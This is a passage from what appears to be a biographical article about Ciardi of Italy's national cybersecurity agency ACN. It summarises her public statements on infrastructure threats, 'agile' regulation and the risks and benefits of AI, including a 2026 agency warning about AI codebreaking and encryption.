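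Her examples were health care, electricity, gas and water, which all depend on computers. An attack on a hospital's network, for instance, can stop treatment as well as expose patients' data. She called the threat "existential", a word that fits the worst case, a long failure of several essential services at once, better than the average month. By ACN's own figures, many of the events recorded in that period had no confirmed impact.

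This way of speaking reflects her move from pursuing offenders to keeping services running. Ciardi also argued that a secure country that invests in technology can compete authoritatively on an international level, and that Italy and Europe "absolutely must" take part. Her remarks, as reported by Adnkronos, set out a general direction without giving spending figures or listing projects.

At the same conference she rejected deregulation, saying that technology, and AI in particular, is too powerful to leave without rules. She called for "agile and intelligent" regulation that contains extreme risks without hampering companies or slowing development.

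Ciardi did not say which obligations to drop or soften. That is the difficult question, since few people would argue for clumsy regulation. She was also speaking as a senior official of a regulator. The long deadline ACN set for newcomers to the NIS 2 list may be an example of the flexibility she meant. It gives companies time to prepare but leaves known weaknesses open for longer.

### Artificial intelligence

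Ciardi's fullest statement on AI is her speech at the Women Economic Forum, held at Luiss University. The forum's programme, *Empowering Change* (2023), lists it on 22 November 2023 in the session "Cybersecurity as an Enabler", introduced by Paola Severino, president of the Luiss School of Law. Decode39 published the text. Ciardi warned that people would find it harder to tell real material from deepfakes, that automation could destroy jobs before workers had time to retrain, and that systems could reproduce the prejudices in their data. She was also concerned that it is difficult to see how a system reaches a result, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible and raises the problem of "loss of control". She did not share the fear of a superintelligence taking over from humans, which she described as almost science fiction. The benefits she cited included better medical care, safer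 roads and early detection of intrusions, though she noted that attackers use AI too. She contrasted four Italian projects to improve the diagnosis and treatment of children with cancer and blood diseases with reports that Iran was using facial recognition to find women without veils. She concluded that society should guide the technology, and that AI should support human decisions and never replace them. She also wanted Italy and Europe to compete in AI research, since no country would withdraw from the race. These aims can conflict, because a government afraid of falling behind has a reason to relax its rules, and she did not explain which should come first.

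By July 2026 she was calling AI "the crucial challenge of our days" and describing ACN as one of the national authorities for it. She sounded more worried than in her 2023 speech when she referred to the "extreme risks" of certain technologies, but she did not specify the risks, so it is unclear whether she has changed her mind about superintelligence. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Cybersicurezza*, ACN warned on 5 December 2026 that AI's rapid progress in mathematics and codebreaking had raised questions about how long today's encryption will remain secure, a danger she had not mentioned in 2023. Because replacing encryption takes a long time, the agency urged companies and public bodies to act immediately, starting with their most critical systems.
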